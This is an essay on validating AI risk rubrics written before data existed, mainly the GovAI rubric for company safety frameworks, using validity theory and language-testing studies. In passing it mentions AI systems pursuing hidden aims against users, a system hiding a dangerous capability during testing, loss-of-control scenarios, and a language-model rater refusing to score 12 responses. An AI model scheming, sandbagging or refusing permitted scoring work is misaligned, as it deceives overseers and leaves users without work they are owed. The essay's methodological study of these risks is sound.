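# Validating AI Risk Rubrics That Were Written Before Any Data Existed

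## What AI risk rubrics are and what they lacked when written

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists what to judge and describes what each score means. Teachers grade essays with rubrics, and in recent years researchers, institutes and companies have written them for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These rubrics may grade how harmful a model's behaviour is, how dangerous a capability would be, or how well a company manages the danger. Experts often wrote them from theory and judgement, before there were cases to grade. A rubric written this way is called a priori, and one whose levels were written after analysing real cases is called data-derived.

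A risk score looks the same to the public, a number or a letter, whether its rubric was based on data or written before any existed (an a priori rubric). Validation means gathering evidence that a score means what its users think it means and can support the decisions they base on it. For an a priori rubric, validation starts only after the wording is set.

### The vocabulary

*What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), by the education researcher James Popham, divides a rubric into evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy. The criteria are the aspects to judge, such as organization or word choice in an essay. A quality definition, or descriptor, is the sentence or paragraph that defines one level. The scoring strategy is either analytic, with a separate score for each criterion, or holistic, with one overall judgement. Some rubrics also split a criterion into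 indicators, which are narrower points to look for. *Rubric for Rubrics*, a guide for rubric writers, includes the indicator "Covers the right content".

A rubric's scores depend mostly on its descriptors, which are easy to get wrong. Popham printed a short rubric for drawing graphs as a model of good practice. A student earns three points for a "completely accurate" graph whose labels are all appropriate, and two points for an "almost completely accurate" one whose labels are almost all appropriate. The two levels differ only by the word "almost", which two teachers may well read differently. The rubric also leaves a gap below the two-point level. The one-point level is for an inaccurate graph with fewer than half of its labels appropriate, so a graph with two thirds of its labels right fits no level. A teacher scoring real graphs would probably discover this gap quickly.

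The rater is the person or language model that applies the rubric to a case. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used both. Two language models scored each response, and two people scored a random sample without seeing the models' scores. One of the models refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, a kind of missing data that human raters seldom produce.

Two more terms come from educational testing. The construct is the property that a score is meant to reflect, such as severity of harm. A cut score, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education, is a point on the scale at or above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently. A pass mark is a cut score, and so is the level of danger at which a company would hold back a model. (Testing specialists also say "criterion" for an outside outcome against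 which they check scores. That is a different thing from the criteria inside a rubric.)

### Three families of AI risk rubric

The most useful way to group AI risk rubrics is by what they grade. One group grades what a model produced or did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) is a severity scale for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its levels range from L0, for a benign run, to L6, for a chain of actions in which a later step makes an earlier harmful one worse. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies a rubric to public reports of AI systems that appeared to pursue hidden aims against their users' wishes. Raters give a report 0 if it has no transcript, and choose the lower score when unsure between two. Before giving 7 or more, they must ask whether a sceptical safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. The researchers intend scores of 7 to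 9, added up over time, to indicate a real trend, so 7 works as a cut score. A well-documented minor incident outranks a dramatic claim without evidence, so the score combines how grave the behaviour was with how good the evidence is, and can't be read as severity alone.

A second family of rubrics grades the level of a risk or capability, often before anything has happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Its severity scale has five levels, each with examples for several kinds of harm. Level 4, "Severe", covers loss of life up to one million people, financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and the breakdown of democratic institutions. Nobody derived these equivalences from a record of events. The upper limits for deaths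 and financial losses equate one death with $10,000, which is very unlikely to have been intended. This family also includes the capability thresholds in companies' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines these thresholds as levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

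The remaining family of rubrics grades what companies do or promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' published policies.

The families also differ in how many cases researchers can collect. A researcher can get a thousand cases of behaviour by running an agent repeatedly. Only about a dozen company policies exist, and researchers can't create more, so any statistic about how raters handle them will be imprecise.

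### The GovAI rubric

In September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a company-practice rubric in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to be able to judge AI safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. The rubric has three broad questions, with seven criteria under the questions and 21 indicators under the criteria.

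| Question | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Commitment difficulty, developer competence, resource commitments |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
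| | Empowerment | Access, resources |
| Can outsiders check either of these? | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review, audits |

The scoring is analytic because the rater grades each criterion separately, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Alaga and colleagues suggested collecting the grades through a survey, a Delphi study or an audit.

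All seven criteria share the same letter grades, so the definition of each grade has to be general. A definition that must fit both "robustness" and "external scrutiny" cannot mention safety margins or auditors, so the rater has to work out what separates a B from a C on each criterion. Popham complained of school rubrics whose top level was "a superior response" and whose next level was a slightly less superior one. The same complaint applies to "gold standard" and "substandard", which are verdicts that do not describe anything a rater could look for. The indicators help by directing the rater's attention, but they do not define the boundary between two grades. Stelling and colleagues object on similar grounds that a high-level criterion such as robustness leaves open which practices would satisfy it.

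The table of indicators also gives "clarity" the same definition as "comprehensiveness", though the body of the paper defines clarity differently. A rater using the table would grade comprehensiveness twice and never grade clarity. The error is small and easy to fix, and the first outside user would quickly report it.

The paper's sample grades could not have exposed such faults, because they are for five hypothetical frameworks. An author who invents both a case and its grade rarely invents a case that falls between two levels.

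In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues listed the GovAI rubric among proposals whose authors had set out criteria "without applying them", and then scored companies on criteria of their own. As of October 2026, it appears that no one has published an application of the rubric to real frameworks, or a study of whether two raters would give the same framework the same grade.

### Four meanings of "no data"

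People often say that a rubric like this one was written without data. This can refer to at least four different gaps, and a rubric may have only some of them.

The most obvious gap is the lack of a sample of cases to write from. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in situations where human rights are at stake, had such a sample. Its researchers revised their rubric over several rounds, each time comparing a language model's scores with those of annotators from the region concerned, until the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A kappa reached by revising until it is high is weaker evidence than the same kappa from a rubric that was never revised, but the revisions do remove faults. The GovAI rubric's writers had little to revise against. Four real frameworks existed when they wrote it, and 13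 more companies had said they would publish one by February 2025. Twelve frameworks were public by late 2025, which was too late to shape the rubric's wording, but researchers can still use them to test it.

Scales for catastrophic risk normally have no cases at their upper levels, even when they have plenty at the lower ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by their severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, with economic impact as a proxy for both. It takes the scenarios from the literature because there is no stock of real ones. Without upper-level cases, errors at those levels can go unnoticed. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, three language models applied an agent-severity scale with excellent overall agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect), yet all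 three scored every true L6 chain as L4. If the test set had stopped at L5, it would have missed this error and the scale would have looked sound.

In the GovAI rubric, the empty level is the A grade. Stelling and colleagues gave the best of twelve frameworks a score of 34% on their own criteria, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have reached only 54%. Their criteria and weights differ from GovAI's, so these scores are only loose evidence, but it seems likely that no real framework yet deserves an A on most of GovAI's seven criteria.

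The GovAI rubric also lacks any record of how raters apply its wording. No one has published a grade for a real framework, let alone two independent grades for the same one. This is the least excusable of the four gaps because a few raters could begin to fill it in a few weeks, without waiting to see how AI develops.

Data on outcomes are the hardest to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with industries that state acceptable risk as a frequency. American aviation allows at most one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Operating experience can show that such figures are wrong if they are badly off. AI companies mostly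 use capability thresholds instead, as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm, without stating either. There is no comparable record to show whether a threshold is set at the right level.

The most important outcome for the GovAI rubric is whether frameworks with good grades keep risks acceptable, but there is no data on this to compare the grades with. There is now some evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Someone could now grade the frameworks as they stood in 2024 on feasibility and compliance, and check whether low grades went with later retreats. With so few companies, the result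 would be weak evidence.

The GovAI rubric had all four gaps when it was published. Two of them, the missing cases and the missing outcomes, have since partly closed without any effort from the rubric's authors.

### Why the authors did not wait

Risk managers ordinarily write criteria before anyone assesses a risk. Ziosi and colleagues place this step in the planning stage, so that the people who later decide whether a risk is acceptable already know what "acceptable" means. AI risk criteria are unusual because they are based on so little experience.

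Other dangerous industries got that experience from accidents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers may not be able to learn the same way. Some harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons, could be irreversible or global, leaving no second chance to apply the lesson. Capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. An AI system might also hide a dangerous capability during testing, so the data would lack even the warning signs. If these reasons hold, a rubric could not have a full set of cases at its highest level until after the harms it was meant to help prevent.

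The other reason to write a rubric early is that a company that sets its own standard after seeing its own results can always pass. Stelling and colleagues point out that once a company states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, outsiders can see when the company weakens it. The reviewers whom Axios quoted could describe the retreat from pause commitments as "moving the goalposts" only because the earlier commitments were on record. Ziosi and colleagues describe a slower version of the same problem. Many developers now measure risk against a baseline such as a competitor's model, and if every baseline rises together, absolute risk can grow without anyone noticing. A fixed outside rubric does not drift in that way. Such a rubric was also timely in 2024, when 13 companies were due to publish frameworks within months and could still change their drafts.

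California's SB-53 has since introduced fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which makes an outside standard for the promises themselves more useful.

A rubric's wording can still be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards for AI risk management call for objectives to be set early yet revised continually, and that it is hard to tell when an organisation knows enough to commit to them. Rubric writers face the same choice. If they leave the wording alone, they keep a fixed reference point but also keep any mistakes in it. If they correct the wording as cases arrive, the companies they grade can fairly ask which version applies to them.

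## What it means to validate a rubric after its wording is fixed

Researchers can still study how well a rubric works after its wording is fixed. Whether such a study could validate the rubric depends on what validity is, which specialists in educational and psychological testing have debated for at least seventy years.

### Validity as support for an interpretation

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook published jointly by three American professional associations, is now widely followed. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes its definition of validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Under this definition, validity is a matter of degree and applies to interpretations of scores, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A grade for an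 AI safety framework might accurately summarize what the company has promised but poorly predict what it will do. The definition does not require the evidence to be gathered at any particular time.

The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Testers at the time often checked a test against a criterion, the outcome it was supposed to predict. That doesn't work for a property like anxiety, which no single outcome captures. Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down what a theory of the property predicts and checking many of those predictions. In their invented example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of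 tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which ought to go with ambition. These results favour the anxiety interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that one validates "only a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself.

A construct's nomological network is the web of relations it is expected to have with other things. Nobody has published one for the robustness grade in the GovAI rubric, but someone could. For example, outside testers should find it harder to get past the safeguards of companies with good grades, and a document should not get a better grade merely for being longer.

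When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. Suppose that companies with good grades for compliance abandoned their pledges as often as the rest. The grades might not measure compliance, written commitments might have little effect on what any company does, or a dozen companies might be too few to show a difference. One such result would not show which explanation was right. Still, Cronbach and Meehl thought that a claim could not survive repeated negative results, and that nobody should base a final decision on a test until the evidence was in. Until then, its scores could at best suggest things to investigate.

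Some recent rubric writers accept this limit. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for judging work that people produce with AI's help, describes its cut points and equal weights as provisional. It also states that its worked scores demonstrate how to use the framework but do not show whether independent raters would agree.

Messick's 1989 definition of validity covers both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them, as Kane (1990) notes in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Messick also proposed five sources of evidence, which Cook and Hatala (2016) explain for medical educators in *Validation of educational assessments*. Content evidence concerns whether a rubric's criteria reflect the construct. Response-process evidence concerns how raters get from a case to a score, and internal structure includes agreement between raters and the relations among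 criteria. The other two sources are relations with other measures and the consequences of using the scores. Only content evidence can come entirely from the design stage. The other four sources require scores, so that evidence can't be collected until raters have used some version of the rubric, whether or not the rubric was originally based on data.

### Validity as a fact about the instrument

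The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected this approach in 2004. In their view, a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid, but it isn't part of what makes the test valid.

This standard is hard to meet for risk, because someone would have to show that a company's riskiness is a real property and that it affects the company's grade. Whether the property exists is arguable. Risk could be a real tendency of a company's models and procedures to end in harm, much as fragility is a real tendency of glass, or it could be a summary of what observers expect. Severity scales add another difficulty, because a level that equates deaths with a financial loss depends partly on how someone values lives in money.

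The causal condition, that risk influences the grade, is probably harder to meet because raters grade a document written by the company's staff. Risk does influence the grade if dangerous practices leave traces in the text. But if a company hires a better writer, its grade may rise without any change in its risk, and to that extent the grade measures the quality of the document. Rubrics for behaviour meet the condition more easily because the rater reads a record of what the agent did.

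Borsboom's view is useful for discouraging researchers from collecting correlations without asking what produces them, but it is less helpful to an official who has to decide this year how to respond to a C.

### One grade and the decision it leads to

Kane's approach suits that official better. He asks anyone who proposes to use a score to write out the reasoning from the score to a conclusion or an action, which he calls the interpretive argument. The evidence for each step is then weighed in a separate validity argument. Kane usually divides the reasoning into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a rater gives one company's framework a C for robustness on the GovAI rubric, and a regulator plans to inspect companies with a C or lower first.

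The scoring inference is the step from the framework's text to its grade of C. It holds if the C reflects what the document says about safety margins, redundancies, stress testing and revisions. The evidence would include records of how the raters were chosen and trained, their notes on which passages led to each grade, and think-aloud sessions in which they choose between a B and a C. The general grade definitions are the weak point in this inference.

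Generalisation is the inference that the framework would get the same C from any competent rater on any day. To support it, several raters would grade the framework independently, then again some weeks later. In an exam, this inference also depends on whether the questions sample the subject fairly, and for a framework it depends on which documents the rater reads. A company may keep its stress-testing plans in a separate report, and the C might become a B if the rater read that too.

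Extrapolation is the inference from the document to the company. The regulator cares about the text only as a sign of whether the safeguards would withstand errors and surprises. *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in the health professions, quotes Kane's remark that his inferences are "intended as examples and not as a checklist", and it makes sense to split extrapolation into two inferences here. The first is that the company does what the document promises, and the second is that the promised measures work. Compliance records would be evidence about the first, but only tests of the safeguards, or a record of their failures, would be evidence about the second.

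The decision inference leads from weak safeguards to an early inspection, and it can fail even if every earlier step holds. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, the results lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane writes more generally that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it, and that rejecting the use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation.

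The regulator would need evidence that C is a sensible cutoff, and that inspections of companies below it find enough problems to justify their cost. Someone would also have to watch for companies that rewrite their documents to please the graders. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each of them. If the C might really be a B, a fine would be much harder to defend than an early inspection, which takes up some of the company's staff time.

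Evidence is often weakest at the end of the chain, where scores are used to make decisions. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* concerns a checklist for surgical teams that more than 50 experts from 13 countries had agreed on in earlier work. The later study found support for scoring and generalisation, partial support for extrapolation, and the least support for decisions. The scores could therefore guide training but could not yet justify accrediting anyone. The study established which uses the scores could support even though the checklist's content was already settled.

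Kane advises validators to concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions. He complained in 1990 that a lack of guidance encouraged them to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. For a framework grade, the easiest evidence to get is agreement between raters, but no amount of agreement tests the most doubtful assumption, which is that good documents go with safe conduct. The testing standards of the day would have helped only a little, because 16 of the 25 standards on validity dealt with evidence from criteria, which AI risk rubrics mostly lack.

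### The argument that it is too late

A sceptic could object that all of this comes too late for a rubric like GovAI's. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rubric's validity is built in when its authors design it.
2. The authors of an a priori rubric design it without data.
3. So no later study can make the rubric valid.

Alaga and colleagues had very little data, but data is probably not the only way to make a rubric valid. An expert may know the subject well enough to choose the right criteria without it.

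The premise about design is partly right, because statistics can't make up for an important criterion that a rubric's authors forgot. But it doesn't fit either of the main theories of what validity is. If validity is a degree of support, new evidence can add to it whenever the evidence arrives. If Borsboom is right, a rubric's scores either respond to the property or they don't, and a later study can show which. On that view, the sceptic is right that the study didn't make the rubric valid, but data at the design stage wouldn't have done so either, except by leading the authors to better wording.

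Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer shows how much later evidence can strengthen a measure. The idea of temperature began with how hot things felt, and people first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings then proved more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and a theory of heat eventually explained why. Later evidence was less favorable to the Rorschach inkblot test. Its users interpreted some signs by a rationale they had worked out in advance, and each time such a sign matched an outside criterion, the rationale gained a little support. But by 1955 there was enough negative evidence for Cronbach and Meehl to reject the system as a whole.

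A rubric's origin is separate from its quality. Two rubrics for the behaviour of AI agents could match word for word even if one author wrote hers from intuition in an afternoon and the other analysed 500 incident reports first. If a rater applied both in the same way to the same transcript, the scores would be the same, including any errors. They would therefore be equally valid for any given use.

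The 500 reports affect what people can reasonably believe on the day of publication. Readers of the data-derived rubric have grounds to expect that its levels fit real incidents, while readers of the other have only its author's judgement. But the evidence concerns what scores from these words mean, so it bears on both rubrics as soon as someone notices that the words match. It therefore gives the data-derived rubric no lasting advantage in validity, even if more support means more validity under the definition in the *Standards*. The intuitive author could also gather similar evidence afterwards by having raters try her rubric on 500 incidents.

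In practice, the two wordings would almost never match. An author who has no cases to work from is more likely to leave gaps and to write levels that no case fits. That is a good reason to test an a priori rubric more thoroughly, but not to disregard the results.

The sceptic's best reply is that a later study can expose a fault in a rubric but cannot repair it. Repairing it means changing the wording, which in effect creates a new rubric that needs its own evidence. For example, GovAI's table gives clarity and comprehensiveness the same definition. Fifty raters could confirm that the two always get the same grade, and the table would still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl likewise held that any rescoring or new interpretative procedure needs fresh data, just as a new test would.

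This seems right, but it only helps the sceptic if the study finds a serious fault. If raters agree and the grades predict what they should, the evidence supports the original wording and nothing needs repair. Even with some faults, a rubric can still support a narrower use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that imperfect measurements can support valid claims if the claims are modest enough. GovAI grades that failed to predict how companies behave might still describe what companies have promised. A new interpretation would need new data, but this one is an early step in the original argument, so the evidence on scoring and generalisation would already cover it.

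### Validating, calibrating and revising

Validating a rubric, in the strict sense, means gathering evidence about its scores without changing its wording. It differs from revision, which changes the wording, and from calibration, which trains raters by having them score practice cases, compare results and agree on how to read a phrase such as "gold standard". People sometimes use "validating" more loosely for any work that improves confidence in a rubric, including revision.

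Calibrating raters is easy to mistake for validating the rubric. The published wording stays the same, but the raters now share rules that are not in it. Suppose they decide that a framework without an outside auditor can get no more than a C for external scrutiny. Their ratings will agree more often, but someone who downloads the rubric won't know about the rule. The results then apply only to the rubric used with that training. The raters could publish their rule in a manual, although the manual would then arguably be part of the rubric.

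After a revision, some of the earlier evidence may still apply to the unchanged criteria. Cook and Hatala advise judging this case by case, based on how much the new situation differs from the one where the evidence was collected.

A data-derived rubric also needs fresh cases, because its developers have usually revised it many times before anyone else sees it. Suppose a developer tries ten wordings on the same 20 cases and keeps the one that best matches an expert's grades. Suppose also that each wording would match the expert 70% of the time in the long run, and that the wordings err independently. On average, the best of the ten will match the expert on about 17 of the 20 cases, or 85%, but on 20 new cases the same wording will match on only about 14. The three extra matches were luck, and the developer cannot tell this from the original sample. HEARSAYBENCH's kappa could be too high for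 the same reason. Cronbach and Meehl had a similar worry about theories that researchers had "gerrymandered" to fit the peculiarities of a first sample.

Fresh cases should also come from the setting where people will use the scores. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that validity evidence does not "travel" with a tool. Evidence that an exam identifies medical students ready to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using that exam to license paediatricians. Similarly, a rubric derived from chatbot conversations would need new evidence before anyone used it on agents that can move money or delete files.

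### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Construct validity has received limited attention in the practice of AI evaluation, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), but a growing literature applies testing theory to it, including work on definitions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme that distinguishes a background concept, the loose set of meanings around a word, from a systematised concept, an explicit definition. The definition comes before the instrument, which then produces the measurements. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* observes that AI researchers appear to skip the definition and go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

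The GovAI rubric is meant to show whether a framework would keep risks acceptable, but "acceptable" could mean below a stated frequency of deaths, no worse than a rival's model, or tolerable to an informed public. Whoever validates the grades has to choose a meaning, and people who choose differently may disagree about whether the rubric works. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of two psychologists, one who counts only overt assault as aggression and one who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test works may convince the other that it fails. A validator can define "acceptable" after the rubric is written, but should do so before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may choose a definition that fits the scores.

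Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make. An AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra too, because the techniques overlap. Saying that the system reasons like a human expert goes much further beyond the test results, and a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond them.

They use five forms of validity. Content validity concerns whether the evaluation covers what it should. External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings. Criterion validity concerns whether the result predicts an observable outcome or agrees with a trusted measure. Construct validity concerns whether the result reflects the intended abstract property. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the result. All five matter in principle, but some are trivial for a given claim. The table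 applies the five forms to a good grade for external scrutiny.

| Claim based on the grade | Type of claim | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The document commits the company to an outside audit | Observable, and the rater observed it | Content; also external, if the claim extends to other documents |
| The company will complete an outside audit within a year | Observable, but the rater observed something else | Criterion: later audit records |
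| The company is open to outside correction | Abstract | Construct: agreement with other measures of openness, and little relation to, say, the company's publicity budget |

Salaudeen and colleagues want an explicit nomological network for abstract claims, and they say that AI evaluation still lacks one. They also draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even if its construct is poorly defined. On that view, framework grades that reliably predicted broken pledges would be useful to a regulator even if nobody agreed on what "credibility" means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' scheme to evaluations of loss of control, a use close to AI risk rubrics, but left out criterion validity because there was no established gold standard.

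A scoring instrument can fail even when the construct it measures is clear, so *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines an existing framework's scoring instrument separately. In that instrument, a language model makes six component judgements on each of nine cognitive dimensions, and supplies excerpts as evidence and a confidence score. A rubric written before any data existed needs the same kind of check if it uses a language model as its rater.

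Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single coefficient could generally express construct validity, but they showed how to set limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher has defined as separate from creativity, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share. The share that reflects creativity therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. With enough graded frameworks, a researcher could set similar limits for a risk rubric by correlating its scores with document length instead of arithmetic knowledge, and with safeguard test results instead of the laboratory task.

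Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why averaging more scores may not bring the answer closer to the truth. Most AI evaluations assume in effect that

observed score = true score + random error,

where the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption, because the phrasing of a question or the settings of a model can shift performance systematically. A more realistic equation has another term:

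observed score = true score + systematic shift + random error.

The same equation also applies to grades from language-model raters. Averaging over many raters reduces the random error but does not remove any shift they share. If a hundred raters all favoured fluent prose, their average grade would be very precise but still wrong because of that shared preference.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, combines two ways of modelling benchmark scores. Factor models, which come from social science, explain many scores by a few hidden capabilities, but the main factor they find tends to be a stand-in for the language model's size. Scaling laws, which computer scientists use, predict performance from size but ignore measurement error. Kearns's method uses size to help estimate capabilities and uses those capabilities to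 predict scores, while allowing for error. On data from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than the factor models after accounting for complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law models.

A factor analysis of company grades could go wrong in the same way, producing an apparent "safety" factor that mostly tracked how large and well staffed each company was. Nobody can check this at present, because factor models need far more graded companies than there are frameworks. It would be more realistic to try this with behaviour rubrics.

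## How expert-written rating scales fared when they were tested

AI risk rubrics are too new to have much of a track record, but experts in other fields have been writing rating scales for decades. Researchers have since tested how well some of these scales work, including ones used in language testing, medical research and computer security. Their studies show which faults occur in scales based largely on expert judgement, and whether better instructions for raters can fix those faults or the scales need rewording.

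### Language tests

Language testers often call a priori scales "armchair" scales. Dawson (2016) explains in *In-House Rating Scale Development* that the developers of these scales use expert knowledge, such as theories of how people learn a language or the aims of a course, to work out what to expect. The testing researcher Glenn Fulcher and two colleagues contrast this with methods based on performance data, which can also draw on how assessors talk about performances. Dawson attributes most problems with armchair scales to expectations that don't match reality.

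Dawson had this trouble himself when he revised a scale for grading students' oral presentations at a Sino-British university in Ningbo. The old scale asked assessors for eleven separate scores, and its levels often differed only by an adjective, such as "effective" or "satisfactory" organization. Short of time, Dawson wrote fuller descriptors without first observing presentations, then cut them into strips and asked tutors to put them back in order. The tutors couldn't place some descriptors because the wording was unclear or the next level was too similar. He could fix those without watching students present. But the scale also had five levels for every component, to fit the university's marks out of 100, and on some components, such as the opening of a presentation, students clearly didn't perform at five different levels. In hindsight, Dawson thought the work should have begun with assessors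 watching presentations. The GovAI rubric's shared letter grades carry a similar risk, because frameworks may not fall into that many recognisable levels on every criterion.

Some data-derived scales replace level descriptions with boundary questions. Their developers compare samples of real performances, work out what separates the better from the worse, and turn each difference into a yes-or-no question. A rater reaches a score after two or three answers. For an AI safety framework, one question might be "Has the company named an outside auditor?", and a "no" would rule out a B for external scrutiny.

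Boundary questions are harder to reuse. Upshur and Turner, who developed the approach, compare the assumptions behind different scales in *Systematic effects in the rating of second-language speaking ability* (1999). Some scales assume that the speaking task doesn't affect the rating, and others assume that tasks differ only in difficulty, which the scorer can adjust for. Scales derived from data often assume instead that the signs of ability change with the task and with the people taking the test. Competence sounds different in telemarketing than in psychotherapy, for example. If that is right, a question that works well for one task may be useless for another, and each new use needs a new scale. A scale written in general terms avoids this problem only if its terms mean the same thing in every setting.

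Ute Knoch compared the two approaches directly using DELNA, a diagnostic test of English that the University of Auckland gives new students. Its writing scale was a priori, and such scales are often vague. *'Little coherence, considerable strain for reader'* (Knoch, 2007) gives the examples of "a clear progression of ideas" and "lacking logical sequencing", which each rater has to interpret. For the larger comparison, reported in *Diagnostic assessment of writing* (Knoch, 2009), she built a second scale from students' essays and had ten trained raters use both.

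According to Brenchley's (2010) review of Knoch's book *Diagnostic Writing Assessment*, Knoch began with a pilot on 15 essays, which left her with 26 measurable features of writing, such as the number of hedges. She then analysed 601 essays and found that 17 of the features distinguished students at different DELNA levels. From these she wrote descriptors, some as precise as "11-15 self-corrections". The ten raters then scored the same 100 essays with each scale.

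The new scale did better in most respects. Raters agreed more and were better at telling a student's strengths from weaknesses. The halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate score, was weaker. Most of the raters preferred the new scale, although Knoch judged the old one more practical. The old scale also separated students more sharply when she combined all the scores, which she attributed to the new scale covering information that the old one missed. The halo effect may also have contributed, because totals spread out more when all of a student's scores rise and fall together than when high scores on one trait offset low scores on another.

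Brenchley points out that all ten raters already worked with DELNA and, despite training on the new scale, would have known the old one much better. That probably worsened the new scale's results, so its advantage may be larger than it looked. The pilot was also very small, which may help explain why nine of the 26 features selected from it did not distinguish the levels in the main study.

The improvement could have come from the data behind the new scale or from its much greater detail, and the study can't separate the two. Someone writing a scale without data could also have specified "11–15 self-corrections". The numbers would have been guesses, but raters might still have agreed more, because counting leaves less to interpretation. Knoch's data also depended on the old scale, because she kept the features that distinguished students at different DELNA levels. If DELNA raters had been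 rewarding the wrong things, some of those features could have been wrong too.

A scale's levels also need to be in the right order. *Rating scales for assessing academic speaking* (Berger, 2016) tested this for two scales that experts from four Austrian universities had written for students finishing an English degree. Berger broke the level descriptions into 174 fragments, such as "Can respond to comments", shuffled them, and asked 21 teachers who had never seen the scales to sort them into three levels. The teachers agreed moderately well with one another, and their order matched the experts' fairly well.

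But sorting shows only what teachers believe, and they could all share the same mistaken idea of how students improve. Berger therefore recorded 153 performances by 78 students and asked eight teachers to judge how accurately the fragments described the performances. He analysed the nearly 22,000 judgements with a Rasch model, which places all the fragments on one scale of difficulty.

Most of the fragments rose in difficulty as intended. A few fell at unexpected points in the order that made sense on reflection, which suggested to Berger that the scale writers had misunderstood those skills. The sorting data and the performance data gave similar orders of difficulty, but agreed less well on which level each fragment belonged to. Berger concluded that the scales as written were not ready for use. He kept the fragments that worked, reworded some weaker ones and removed the worst.

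He also advised authors to use each descriptor at only one level, to make it specific, and to describe what people do instead of what they can do. In an AI safety framework, such a descriptor would read "the company tests its safeguards every quarter" instead of "the company can test its safeguards."

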